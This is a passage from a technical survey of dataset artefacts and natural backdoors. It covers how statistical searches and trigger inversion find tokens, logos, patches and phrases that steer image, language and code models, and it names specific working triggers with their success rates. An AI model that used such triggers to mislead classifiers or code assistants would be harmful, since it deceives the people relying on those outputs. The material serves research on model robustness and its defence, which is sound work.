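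The study obtained triggers by trigger inversion, which searches a trained model for an input feature that reliably forces a chosen output. Every trigger it reports for one code model, CodeBERT, contained at least one biased token, such as "filename", which had a score of 6.5. But the five highest-scoring tokens worked only slightly better than random tokens when inserted alone. Scoring tokens one at a time can therefore identify part of a trigger without finding the whole trigger.

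### Word pairs, sentence length and grammar

Combinations of words can determine the label even when no single word is correlated with it. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so every single-word z-score is zero. But each pair determines the label, so a model could memorise the pairs without learning what "not" does.

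Testing pairs of words is possible but takes a lot of computation, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words has about five billion pairs. Testing that many also raises the Bonferroni threshold to about 6.9, so a pair that occurs only in positive reviews would need 49 occurrences to pass, and most pairs are much rarer than the words in them. Testing only adjacent words is more manageable because far fewer combinations occur.

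The same z-score works for any feature that a program can compute. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) applies it to single words, pairs of adjacent words, hypothesis length, the ratio of hypothesis length to premise length, and the word overlap between the two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues had already found that length and overlap are related to the label in SNLI. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% in the other two classes, presumably because some workers wrote entailments by just deleting words from the premise.

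All of these searches need somebody to think of the feature beforehand. A partial-input model, such as the classifier given only hypotheses, doesn't need this. If it beats guessing, the part of the input it is given must contain clues to the label. Wu and colleagues add such a model's predictions to their list of features, which covers clues that nobody has named. A good score shows that artefacts exist but doesn't identify them. The model also misses any artefact that involves the part of the input it isn't given, such as the overlap between hypothesis and premise.

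Grammatical patterns can also be artefacts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in a dataset. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most questions with this template in the training data are about geography, a model may learn to associate the template itself with geography. In one example, a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template.

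A search for such templates labels each word with its part of speech, counts the sequences that recur, and compares their frequencies across subject areas, or domains. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive in a domain when its frequency within that domain is significantly higher than its frequency in the whole dataset:

P(template | domain) > P(template).

By Bayes' rule, P(template | domain) / P(template) equals P(domain | template) / P(domain). The logarithm of this ratio is the PMI between template and domain, so the definition applies the older word–label comparison to grammar and subject matter. The definition does not specify a test for "significantly", but the z-score would work. If a template occurs in 1% of all prompts and in 3% of 2,000 geography prompts, then z = 0.02/√(0.01 × 0.99/2,000), or about 9.

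This search requires dividing the data into domains, and its results depend on how finely the data is divided. It also requires choosing a template length, because short sequences occur everywhere and long ones may be too rare to test. Shaib and colleagues avoided these difficulties in the synthetic dataset they built to study the effect by giving each domain a single template of its own, but templates and domains would match much less neatly in ordinary data.

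### Image statistics

Images have no vocabulary, so a search for artefacts has to construct its own features. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, derive them from the statistics of ImageNet. They look for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, apply statistical controls to remove links that could be due to chance, and then test the remaining patterns on trained models. Unlike adversarial noise, these patterns come from the dataset, and the models are used only to check them. The patterns moved predictions in the expected direction on several architectures, which is consistent with the weakness coming from their shared training data.

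One simple way to find artefacts is to subtract the average image of the whole dataset from the average image of a class. The objects vary and mostly blur away, but anything that recurs in the same place remains, such as a border, a colour cast or a logo in one corner. A watermark whose position varies between images would also blur away, so finding it requires a statistic that doesn't depend on position.

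Controls for chance matter even more for pixels than for words. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Testing each number for each of 1,000 classes means about 150 million tests, and a threshold of 3 would produce about 200,000 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring pixels vary together. A common alternative is to shuffle the labels at random, repeat the entire search and record the highest score. After many shuffles, the defender keeps only the patterns whose scores on the real labels exceed nearly all the recorded maxima. Shuffling the labels leaves the images unchanged, so the resulting threshold accounts for how pixels vary together.

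Other searches use larger units than pixels. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) searches existing image collections for physical objects that appear alongside the objects being classified and could act as triggers. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) starts with a trained ImageNet classifier and visualises the main components of its internal features to see what each responds to. People can usually recognise these components, but the search covers only what that classifier has learned, and another model trained on the same images may have learned something else.

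### Deciding which features are artefacts

Most features that score highly are legitimate, as "excellent" is in film reviews, so somebody has to sort the list. Researchers disagree about how.

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that in tasks that require understanding language, every link between a single feature and the label is spurious, including the link between "amazing" and praise. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and works out the sentiment from the whole sentence. The link reflects how often reviewers use the word in each way, and a model that relies on it has learned those frequencies but not how words combine. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries information about the label, and they want data for testing understanding to meet this condition. They accept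 that exploiting "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. They also acknowledge an exception in their own analysis of grammar. Phrases beginning with "of" almost never attach to the verb "have", so that pair's very strong link to one label is a fact about English and not an artefact.

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that the rule stops at an arbitrary point. Context can reverse the meaning of a pair or triple of words just as it can reverse the meaning of one, so by the same reasoning pairs and triples are spurious too. If developers balanced every combination up to the length of the longest document, the data would contain nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that many of these correlations are worth keeping. A person asked who the president of the United States is assumes the question is about the present, although in another context it might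 be about 2019 or a television series. A model needs such default assumptions because most text leaves its context unstated. These are good arguments against removing every correlation from a training set, but weaker ones against using the z-score to list suspected artefacts, because listing them doesn't change the data.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, classes a feature as a harmful artefact if it predicts the label even though the label is counterfactually invariant to it, meaning that changing the feature does not change the correct answer. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label if reviewers happen to like pizza. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves it unchanged, so "pizza" is the harmful artefact.

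Eisenstein's toy model shows why we cannot make this distinction by counting. Reviews are about pizza or sushi, and a number α controls how strongly praise goes with pizza, so that the positive share of pizza reviews is (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.25 the share is 62.5%, and 400 such reviews give "pizza" a z-score of 5. The word "delicious" could easily have the same counts, and telling the two apart requires knowing what the words mean. The model also shows how rarely language would satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition. For every part of the sentence to be uninformative, α must be zero and negation must occur in exactly half of the positive and half of the negative reviews. Even then, adding "not" to a sentence would reverse its sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that a feature must correlate with the label to be spurious in this causal sense, but that correlation alone is not enough.

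Replacing words by hand is slow. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) suggests having a language model supply the replacements, and scores each feature's effect on a given label in two ways. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change without the feature, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the given label. Features with low sufficiency are spurious to some degree. The paper concedes that, strictly, this covers every feature, because some context can always change a word's effect, so people have to choose a cut-off in practice.

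The dispute matters less for assessing exposure to attack than for building a benchmark, because an attacker can exploit legitimate features too. "An excellent way to waste an evening" is a complaint, but a classifier that relies on the word "excellent" will misclassify it. Gardner and colleagues are therefore right to be suspicious of such words, but their rule is a poor guide to what to delete. It is more useful to test whether adding a feature changes the model's output when the correct answer stays the same. Features like "pizza" deserve attention first, because no correct answer depends on them and a defender loses little by making the model ignore them.

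### Corpora without labels or public access

A pretraining corpus has no label column, but a search for artefacts can use other parts of the data as labels. Shaib and colleagues use the subject area. *Securing Code Understanding* labels each function in its code-search dataset by whether the accompanying comment contains a word such as "file" or "data". For ordinary web text, the label could be the website a page came from or whether a certain phrase follows.

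Each of these choices requires a guess about which output matters. A defender who wanted to test every word in a 100,000-word vocabulary against every word that might follow it would have to run ten billion tests. Most possible outputs are also rare, which makes the z-score unreliable. For example, if an output normally follows 0.1% of the time, and it follows a particular word once in 20 occurrences, the formula gives z = 6.9, even though there is about a 2% chance of this happening by coincidence. For rare outputs, the defender should calculate the exact binomial probability instead.

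If the training corpus is not public, the nearest substitute is a public collection of similar material. *Securing Code Understanding* uses such collections to check whether the words in its triggers occur in real code. "Filename" appears in 3.66% of the samples in a public Python dataset, while "jupyter" and "eid", which make up another trigger, appear in 0.03% and 0.05%. About 10,900 Python files on the code-sharing site GitHub contain both "jupyter" and "eid". A developer could therefore type the words by accident, but these counts do not measure how often the words accompanied a particular output in a closed model's training data.

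The remaining option is to infer the regularity from the model's behaviour. To test existing models, Shaib and colleagues need to know which datasets a model trained on, but not how often each template occurred with each kind of content. They combine every template with every input and use the model's accuracy as a stand-in for the missing frequencies. If accuracy is high with one domain's template and falls with another's, the model has probably learned to associate the template with the domain. However, accuracy is an indirect measure, because a template's awkward wording can also lower it.

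## Testing whether an image model can be steered by artefacts

A search of the training data yields a list of suspected artefacts, but a model may rely on only some of them. The basic test, used to calculate the attack success rate, is to add an artefact to images from outside the target class and count how often the model assigns them to that class. The tester also runs the model on the same images without the artefact to get a starting rate, because the model probably mistakes a few of them for the target class anyway.

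### Controls for the insertion test

Almost any mark on an image can confuse a model, so the tester should repeat the test with a random patch of the same size, position and contrast. If adding a logo changes the model's prediction to the target class for 30% of images and adding a random patch does so for 2%, most of the effect comes from what the logo shows. Bykov and colleagues made this kind of comparison by testing Latin and Hindi characters as well as Chinese ones.

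Some features push an image towards many classes at once. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026), a study of attacks on models like CLIP, separates this general disturbance from a push towards one target. It runs the altered images through an independent classifier and calculates each class's margin, which is the classifier's raw score for that class minus a type of average over the other classes. It then computes

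S = (change in the target's margin) − (average change in the margins of 16 other classes, chosen at random).

If a feature only hides the object, the margins of all the wrong classes should rise by similar amounts, keeping S near zero. Before running its main tests, the study also set the smallest S that it would count, based on images in which half of every pixel's value came from a real picture of the target class.

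A pasted logo also covers part of the picture, so the model may fail because the object is hidden. To check for this, Qraitem and colleagues blank out the region where the artefact will go and keep only the images that the model still classifies correctly. Their success rate is the share of these images that the model assigns to the target class once the artefact is in place. However, a blank rectangle can itself cause a misclassification, and the tester then discards the image for the wrong reason. The check also cannot work for a watermark or colour filter that covers the whole image. For these, the best available control is a random pattern of the same strength.

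People must still see the original class in the altered image, since otherwise the model may be right to change its answer. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a later version of their 2022 study, includes this requirement in its definition of a backdoor. The researchers approximate the requirement by limiting the trigger's size, which is reasonable for a small patch but not for their "composite" triggers, which replace half of the image with material from another class. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, composite triggers succeeded 99.95% of the time on average. Tao and colleagues find this unsurprising, and a person shown a picture that is half aeroplane might also answer "aeroplane". Asking a few people to label a sample of the altered images, without telling them the target class, would be a better check.

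Testers also need fresh images for the final measurement. Qraitem and colleagues found that ten images per class were enough to estimate an artefact's effect, but they were choosing from 87,000 artefacts. In a two-class task, ten images per class means that each artefact is tested on only ten images from the opposing class. If every artefact had a true success rate of 30%, about 140 of the 87,000 would flip at least eight of those ten images by luck. Qraitem and colleagues therefore measured the final success rates on images that they had not used in the search.

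### Why published success rates are hard to compare

Papers differ in what they count as a success and in which images they include. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, the test set contains 100 images of each, and a trigger is meant to make the model answer "horse". Without the trigger, the model gets 810 of the 900 other images right. With the trigger, it labels 270 of the 900 "horse" and gives another wrong answer for 180. It still labels 95 of the 100 real horses correctly. The table shows five success rates that a paper could report for this trigger, with invented counts for the last two rows.

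| What counts as success | Images included | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | The 900 images of other classes | 450/900 = 50% |
| "Horse" | The whole test set, including horses | 365/1,000 = 36.5% |
| "Horse" | The 900 images of other classes | 270/900 = 30% |
| "Horse" | The 810 images that the model got right before | 225/810 = 27.8% |
| "Horse" among the five most likely classes | The 900 images of other classes | 720/900 = 80% |

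Universal adversarial perturbations have no chosen target, so researchers who study them have to count any wrong answer. Tao and colleagues count only errors towards the target, but divide by the whole test set. If that set includes images of the target class, a trigger that does nothing scores about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. In a task with only two classes, every error is an error towards the target.

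*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) includes only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. This is sensible for one model, but two models can end up being tested on different images. A weak model would probably be tested only on the easy ones, whose predicted labels may also be harder to change.

If an attack counts as successful whenever the target class is among a classifier's top five, it can be credited with successes it did not cause. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), a study of adversarial image generation, found that in one setting the target was in the top five for 280 of 600 images before the attack. The attack succeeded on 82.5% of the other 320 images. Counting the 280 as successes would have raised the rate to about 91%.

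Testing on several models adds a further problem, because a perturbation that badly distorts an image can mislead all of them without exploiting a shared weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that permissive tests can overestimate how well attacks transfer between models. It generally uses only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. Publishing the number of images the model assigned to each class before and after the attack is a simple remedy for most of these problems, because it lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

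### Natural backdoors in untampered models

Tao and colleagues searched for natural backdoors in 54 models downloaded from trusted sources. Forty were image classifiers, half trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10, and the other 14 classified text. They found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model.

They took the forms of 20 known planted attacks and searched for triggers of the same forms in the clean models. For a patch, the altered image is

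x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where x is the original image, δ is the pattern, m is a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The search adjusts m and δ to minimise

L(f(x′), target) + λk(size/limit)^b.

The term L is small when the model f assigns the altered image to the target class. The other term, a penalty, rises steeply as the trigger approaches the size limit, and λ, k and b control its strength and steepness. Tao and colleagues set the limit at the size of a planted trigger of the same form. They usually searched for triggers using 300 images for ImageNet models and 100 for CIFAR-10 models, then measured success on the whole test set. In their 2022 version, they also checked the method on models with planted triggers. It found triggers that worked, but for some forms they did not look much like the planted ones.

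This search found the small patch described earlier, which sent most of ImageNet's validation images to one class. The patch measures about 22 by 22 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. Tao and colleagues compare it with a planted patch of about 48 by 48 pixels, so the natural trigger covers about a fifth of the area. The table gives average success rates for several forms of trigger on the 20 CIFAR-10 models, using the highest rate found for each model.

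| Form of trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of the image replaced | 99.95% |
| Faint change across the whole image | 95.5% |
| Change in the image's style | 89.8% |
| Small fixed patch | 88.3% |
| Patch whose pattern and position depend on the image | 83.6% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping of lines | 31.5% |

These rates are for triggers meant to work on images of every class, and the search tried only five or six target classes per model. The table shows the best result for each model, so a typical target class would probably give lower rates. Even so, most forms worked on most images. Existing tools for finding planted backdoors found far fewer of these weaknesses, and the best of the three that Tao and colleagues tried found only 65.

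### How much of this comes from the data

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors come mainly from the dataset's composition, with smaller contributions from the model's architecture and training. Their main evidence is that triggers transfer between models. They optimised triggers on three CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, then tried them on five others. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of images, and the least successful worked on about half, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

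Optimising on three architectures at once favours patterns that work widely, so triggers are more likely to transfer in this test. When Tao and colleagues used two models from one architecture family, most triggers were more effective within that family than outside it. One exception was a patch designed to make models mistake one particular class for another, which worked well across families.

They also trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training images, and used each model to make a patch for the same pair of classes. All three patches were mostly blue, and they succeeded on the other models 81% to 96% of the time. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on a few particular images or on one training run. However, any two of the random samples share about 80% of their images, and the experiment didn't include a model trained on different photographs of the same classes.

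Tao and colleagues trained a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and tested its triggers on a ResNet-50, and the ResNet-50's triggers on the ViT. A ViT divides an image into pieces and relates every piece to every other, whereas ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which starts from small neighbourhoods of pixels and combines them. A trigger made on the ViT to have dogs classified as cats worked 80.4% of the time on the ViT and 72.4% of the time on ResNet-50. Triggers from ResNet-50 rarely worked on the ViT. The researchers inspected the triggers and found that the one from the ViT contained features of the target class, while the one from ResNet-50 consisted of random-looking pixels.

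Both models were trained on CIFAR-10, so the dataset alone cannot explain why the ResNet-50 triggers failed on the ViT. The trigger that did transfer may not be an artefact. If it contains pieces of a cat, it may work because both models have correctly learned what cats look like.

Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, changing one training setting at a time. Processing fewer images at each training step made existing triggers around 20% less successful, but they still worked about half the time or more. Changing the learning rate or the length of training made little difference.

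These results make it likely that the data contribute to natural backdoors, but none of the experiments changed the data enough to show that the data are the primary cause.

### Optimised patches and adversarial patterns

Optimised patches could be ordinary adversarial patterns, in which case they would show nothing about artefacts. A colour patch of 22 by 22 pixels contains 1,452 numbers, and a search that can set each one freely might find a working pattern even if nothing like it occurs in the training images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, note that several theories explain adversarial vulnerability through properties of high-dimensional inputs. Roughly, when an input contains very many numbers, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. If this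 were the whole explanation, even a model trained on perfectly balanced data would have natural backdoors.

Transfer between architectures does not establish that patches reflect an artefact, because some adversarial perturbations also transfer. Results on models trained to resist adversarial noise do not establish it either. Patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time on ImageNet models with mild training of this sort. They became too large to count only at the strongest setting, where accuracy on ordinary images was 56%, compared with 76% for a normal model. Resistance to faint noise therefore does not protect against patches, but patches alter their pixels far more than that training allows for, so they could succeed without reflecting any artefact.

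The kinds of trigger that work also give mixed evidence for an explanation based on the data. Tao and colleagues suggest that warping fails because such distortions don't occur in real photographs, which fits that explanation. But they also found a trigger in the frequencies that make up an image, and it succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across the 20 CIFAR-10 models. It looks like raindrops or ripples on water, and there is no obvious reason why that pattern should be common in one class of CIFAR-10.

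A better test is to change the data and retrain the model. For the blue patches, a researcher could count how often blue areas occur with each class, balance them across classes and see whether the patches stop working after retraining. If the patches do stop working, the artefact was at least part of the cause. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) similarly attributes an easily triggered "tennis ball" answer to the nature of ImageNet's tennis-ball images.

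A tester can also start with a suspicious feature of the data and look for its effect in a model. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) does this for CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned web images. A search for unusual images found 798 similar pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset, with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. Trigger inversion then recovered a pattern for the cake from a CLIP model trained on CC3M and from another trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind. This is better evidence of an artefact than an optimised patch alone, because the repeated images were known before the search for a trigger began. The evidence would be stronger still if trigger inversion produced only larger or less effective patterns for captions that are not repeated.

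The objection therefore holds for a single optimised patch, but it matters more to a defender for choosing a remedy than for judging the risk. Someone with a copy of the model and a few hundred images can find a working patch whether or not the weakness came from the data, but cleaning the dataset will help only if it did.

### Logos and text from web images

Qraitem and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using artefacts that already exist. They searched CC12M for standalone graphics and text, using CLIP to find images that matched descriptions such as "a photo of a graphic". They kept the best-matching 1%, about 87,000 artefacts. They checked 1,000 of these by hand and found that fewer than 2% were irrelevant. They divided the artefacts into plain text, graphics containing text and graphics without text, and removed any text that exactly matched a class name. They then pasted the artefacts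 at random positions on images of other classes, ranked them by success and searched for the best position for each of the most successful ones.

The tests covered five tasks: identifying a person's gender, a person's age group, whether someone is smiling, an aircraft's type and the country where a photograph was taken. Each artefact was opaque and a tenth of the image's size. Single artefacts succeeded up to 90% of the time, and combinations of text and graphics came close to 100% in some cases. Text was the most effective, followed by graphics containing text. Artefacts worked best near the top centre of the image, perhaps because headlines and labels often appear there in web images.

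Success rates were higher for the tasks involving people than for aircraft and countries. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that web text often accompanies pictures of people, which could teach models to associate the two. The scoring may also explain part of the difference, because gender and smiling each have only two possible answers, so any error helps the attacker.

Artefacts chosen for one model kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another. They were least effective, but still substantially so, on SigLIP, which uses a different training objective to match images with captions. Models trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered web dataset, were only slightly more resistant than models trained on LAION. DataComp's filters select for image quality and similarity to established benchmarks, and a clear, well-captioned logo can pass both.

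Larger image encoders were more vulnerable to text, probably because they are better at reading it. Li and colleagues had found the opposite for the carton watermark, which had less effect on larger models trained on more data. A model can respond to that watermark without being able to read Chinese, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Some of the successful artefacts are better evidence than others that the weakness came from the training data. Those for the age group "senior" include "senors" and "Retirement", and those for "Japan" include "J^P^N". A model that can read might respond to these because of their spelling or meaning, even if they never occurred with the class in training. Basketball-team logos that lead to "Boeing" are harder to explain this way, but Qraitem and colleagues suggest that their circular and wing-like shapes may be responsible. A brown logo may lead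 to "brown hair" simply because of its colour.

Qraitem and colleagues measure each artefact's effect on a model, but not how often it accompanies the target class in the training captions. The models they tested were also trained mainly on web collections other than CC12M. Their experiments show that common web material can steer these models, and the shared weakness probably comes from similar material in the training sets. To establish that a particular logo is an artefact, somebody would have to count how often it accompanies the target class in the captions of the model's own training data, and check whether logos that do so more often have a larger effect.

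Making the artefacts smaller or more transparent reduced their effect, especially for graphics without text. Describing the artefact in the prompt lowered success rates by up to 15%. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports a defence that suppresses CLIP's text-reading components with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

### Patterns computed from the dataset alone

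Mandal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that weaknesses can come from the data. They computed patterns from ImageNet's statistics, so no optimiser could have fitted the patterns to the quirks of a particular network. Each pattern is a direction in which to alter an image, based on how images of one class differ from the rest. The patterns had more targeted effects than generic image corruptions and worked on both convolutional networks and transformers.

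The effects are weaker than those of optimised patches. The patterns mostly move the target class up the model's ranking, sometimes into the top few answers. They also make the model wrongly choose that class somewhat more often, but not consistently. If a pattern raised a class from 400th place to fourth, the ranking would change greatly, but the attack success rate would be zero under the usual definition.

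Whether this matters depends on how an organisation uses the model. A product that shows only the top answer would often be unaffected. But even if the top answer stays the same, the result could change in an image search that returns the five best matches, or in a moderation system that flags any picture with more than a 5% probability of showing a weapon. The tester should therefore measure success at the threshold the real system uses.

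These patterns may not all be artefacts. The statistics of a class also include its genuine features, such as the orange of goldfish, and controls for chance do not remove those. *GuidedRay* (2026), a study of attacks that use only a model's top answer, shows that ordinary class content can help an attacker. On an ImageNet model, directions taken from real images of the target class succeeded 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions taken from random images of other classes. Some of the effect that Mandal and colleagues measure could also come from genuine features. To separate these from artefacts, a tester could build one pattern from the objects in a class and another from their backgrounds, and compare how much each changes the model's predictions.

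## Testing whether a language or code model can be steered by artefacts

Adding a word to a language model's input is the equivalent of pasting a logo onto a picture. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) gave the first clear evidence that words that steer a model this way can be known dataset artefacts. They searched for single words that would make a model choose the wrong label when placed in front of any SNLI hypothesis, using the model's gradients to decide which word to try next. They ran the search on two inference models and tested whether the words transferred to a third. "Nobody" cut accuracy on entailment examples from about 90% to 0.5% or less on all three.

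Wallace and colleagues then ranked every word in SNLI's hypotheses by its PMI with each label. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction, and the other nine words that pushed models towards contradiction were all above the 97th percentile. The words that pushed models towards the other two labels varied more in rank. "Adoptive", which pushed models towards neutral, was only at the 27th percentile.

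They also tested the link in the other direction by taking words with high PMI straight from the data. For one model, accuracy on entailment examples fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 3.77% with "naked" and 1.45% with "tv". Someone with a copy of SNLI could therefore have found a working trigger without access to the model.

An added word can change the correct answer, though. Adding "no" to "people are outdoors" gives "no people are outdoors", which contradicts a premise about people in a park. Adding "naked" can make a true statement doubtful. But "tv" hardly changes a sentence's meaning, and it did the most damage of the three, so changes of meaning cannot explain the whole result.

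The search rarely found words that pushed models towards entailment. On contradiction examples, the best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models recognise entailment mainly by how many words the two sentences share. A single fixed word cannot raise that overlap for every input, but an attacker who wrote each hypothesis separately could.

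Artefacts explained much less of the attacks' success on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short paragraphs. Each trigger was a false answer surrounded by other words, and an attack succeeded if the model gave exactly that answer. Averaged over four kinds of question, optimised triggers succeeded about 43% of the time on the model they were made for. The false answer alone succeeded 15% of the time, and surrounding it with high-PMI words raised this only to 19%. When Wallace and colleagues shortened each question to "who", "when" or "where", the optimised triggers always worked. The model seems to have selected any phrase of the right type, which word counts would not reveal.

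### Adding a word and taking one away

Adding a word can show that a model responds to it, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary text. *UNMASK* tests for reliance by removing artefacts. One language model rewrites an example to remove the artefact without changing the correct label. A program confirms that the artefact is gone, and a second language model checks the label. A manual audit found that the label was still correct in 94 of 100 rewritten examples. The study then measures how much removing the artefact lowers the classifier's probability for the label associated with it.

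BERT relied on nine of the ten artefacts tested in MultiNLI, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining, relied on six. Three artefacts linked to contradiction affected BERT but had almost no effect on RoBERTa. Neither model relied on one of the strongest artefacts, which pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it raised the odds of contradiction tenfold in the data. A defender therefore has to test each model separately, even when models share a training dataset.

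A removal test can also miss a weakness that an attacker could exploit. *UNMASK* removed 13 features strongly linked to praise or criticism from film reviews, and none of the removals had a significant effect on BERT. But in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) put "bad", "much" and "characters", three of the most frequent words in negative reviews, in front of positive reviews, which cut their classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 91% to 38%. The two studies may have used different classifiers, but redundancy could also explain the difference. Most reviews contain several clues, so removing one changes little, whereas an attacker can keep adding clues until the output changes.

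The "bad, much, characters" result is weak evidence about artefacts, because "bad bad bad" worked equally well. Arockiaraj and colleagues also searched for triggers that read naturally, and their best ones lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 4%. One example is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which might also make a person hesitate if it appeared before a glowing review. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express an opinion from their sentiment triggers. Their best three-word trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", still lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%.

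The 2019 search has little effect on newer language models. When Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried it on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, the models' average score on nine benchmarks rose by 0.4 points. A different search, which favours phrases that make a model less likely to begin its answer as it normally would, found one phrase per model that lowered the average score by 40.2 points. Scores fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, even though the search never used the benchmarks. A model's resistance to older triggers is therefore poor evidence that it is safe from new ones.

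These phrases may be unrelated to artefacts, since Wu and colleagues did not trace them to any training data. They can also be up to 32 tokens long, which is enough to contain an instruction. Hand-written instructions about length, format or caution, chosen to do the most harm on each benchmark, lowered the same models' scores by 12.1 points, so some of the larger loss could come from models following instructions in the phrases.

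### Natural backdoors in code models

Program code suits this kind of test because renaming a variable does not change what the program does. *Securing Code Understanding* used trigger inversion to look for names that would steer untampered code models in 44 scenarios, each combining a model, a task and a target output. Thirty-six of these use three smaller models fine-tuned for four tasks. The other eight use StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, general code models with about a billion parameters each, without further fine-tuning.

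In defect detection, a model decides whether a function contains a vulnerability, and the trigger is meant to reverse that decision. In summarisation, the trigger is meant to replace a word in the model's description of the code with its opposite, such as "open" with "close". In repair, it is meant to replace a symbol in the corrected code with its opposite. The table gives average success rates for the three fine-tuned models.

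| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Summarisation | 5.8% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Repair | 5.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

On summarisation, StarCoder averaged 5.4% and DeepSeek-Coder 7.1%. For the fourth task, code search, the measure is instead the average position of the altered code in the results. In one example, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" raised a snippet containing a hard-coded password-like key from sixth place to second for the query "Read credentials from file".

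The study concludes that natural backdoors are prevalent in code models, but this depends on a broad definition of a backdoor. Tao and colleagues use a stricter one, which requires a trigger to work on most inputs. Of the 38 scenarios with a reported success rate, only three exceed 50%, all in defect detection, and the lowest rate is 0.98%. Renaming a variable at random will also occasionally change a word in a summary, so rates of a few per cent are weak evidence of a backdoor unless a tester also measures the effect of random names.

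The high rates in defect detection may partly reflect weak classifiers. The task has only two possible answers, and UniXcoder is right 65.6% of the time without a trigger. If a model's predictions are often near the decision boundary, they are easy to change. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because CodeT5 is less accurate, at 60.4%, and its triggers rarely worked.

An attack with a low success rate can still matter if the errors it causes are serious. StarCoder correctly summarised one piece of code as closing an item, but after the name "id" was changed to "jupyter_eid", it summarised the code as opening a project. A developer who trusted the second summary could call the wrong function.

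In defect detection, planted triggers succeeded nearly 100% of the time in the same kinds of model. In CodeBERT's last layer, they moved an input's internal representation by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for natural triggers. Inputs with planted triggers also formed a separate cluster, while those with natural triggers stayed mixed in with ordinary code. A test that looks for unusual clusters could therefore pass a model that still has natural backdoors.

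One successful search does not find every trigger. When the researchers restarted their search and excluded words it had already used, it found a much more varied set of triggers with similar success rates.

### Biased names as a cause

Every trigger that the study analysed to find out why it worked contained a token biased towards the target label, although such tokens had little effect on their own. To test whether these tokens mattered, the researchers removed parts of each trigger. Removing "filename" from one five-part trigger for code search moved the average result from 31% to 41% of the way down the list, so the trigger lost much of its effect. Removing a token without this bias usually made little difference.

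This is consistent with biased tokens having a weak effect on their own if the biased token contributes part of the total effect and the other tokens together contribute the rest. The biased token needs some of the other tokens, but any single one of them may be dispensable.

The biased tokens are closely related to their targets. A trigger for searches containing "file" includes "filename", and the trigger for "data" includes "data". The summarisation triggers for "close", "open", "read" and "write" each contain the target word. Developers choose names to indicate what code does, so names are useful evidence for a model's predictions. These triggers therefore resemble "excellent" in a sarcastic review more than the watermark on the cartons. The experiment is good evidence that the models learned from their data to follow names, but weaker evidence that the link between name and label was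 accidental.

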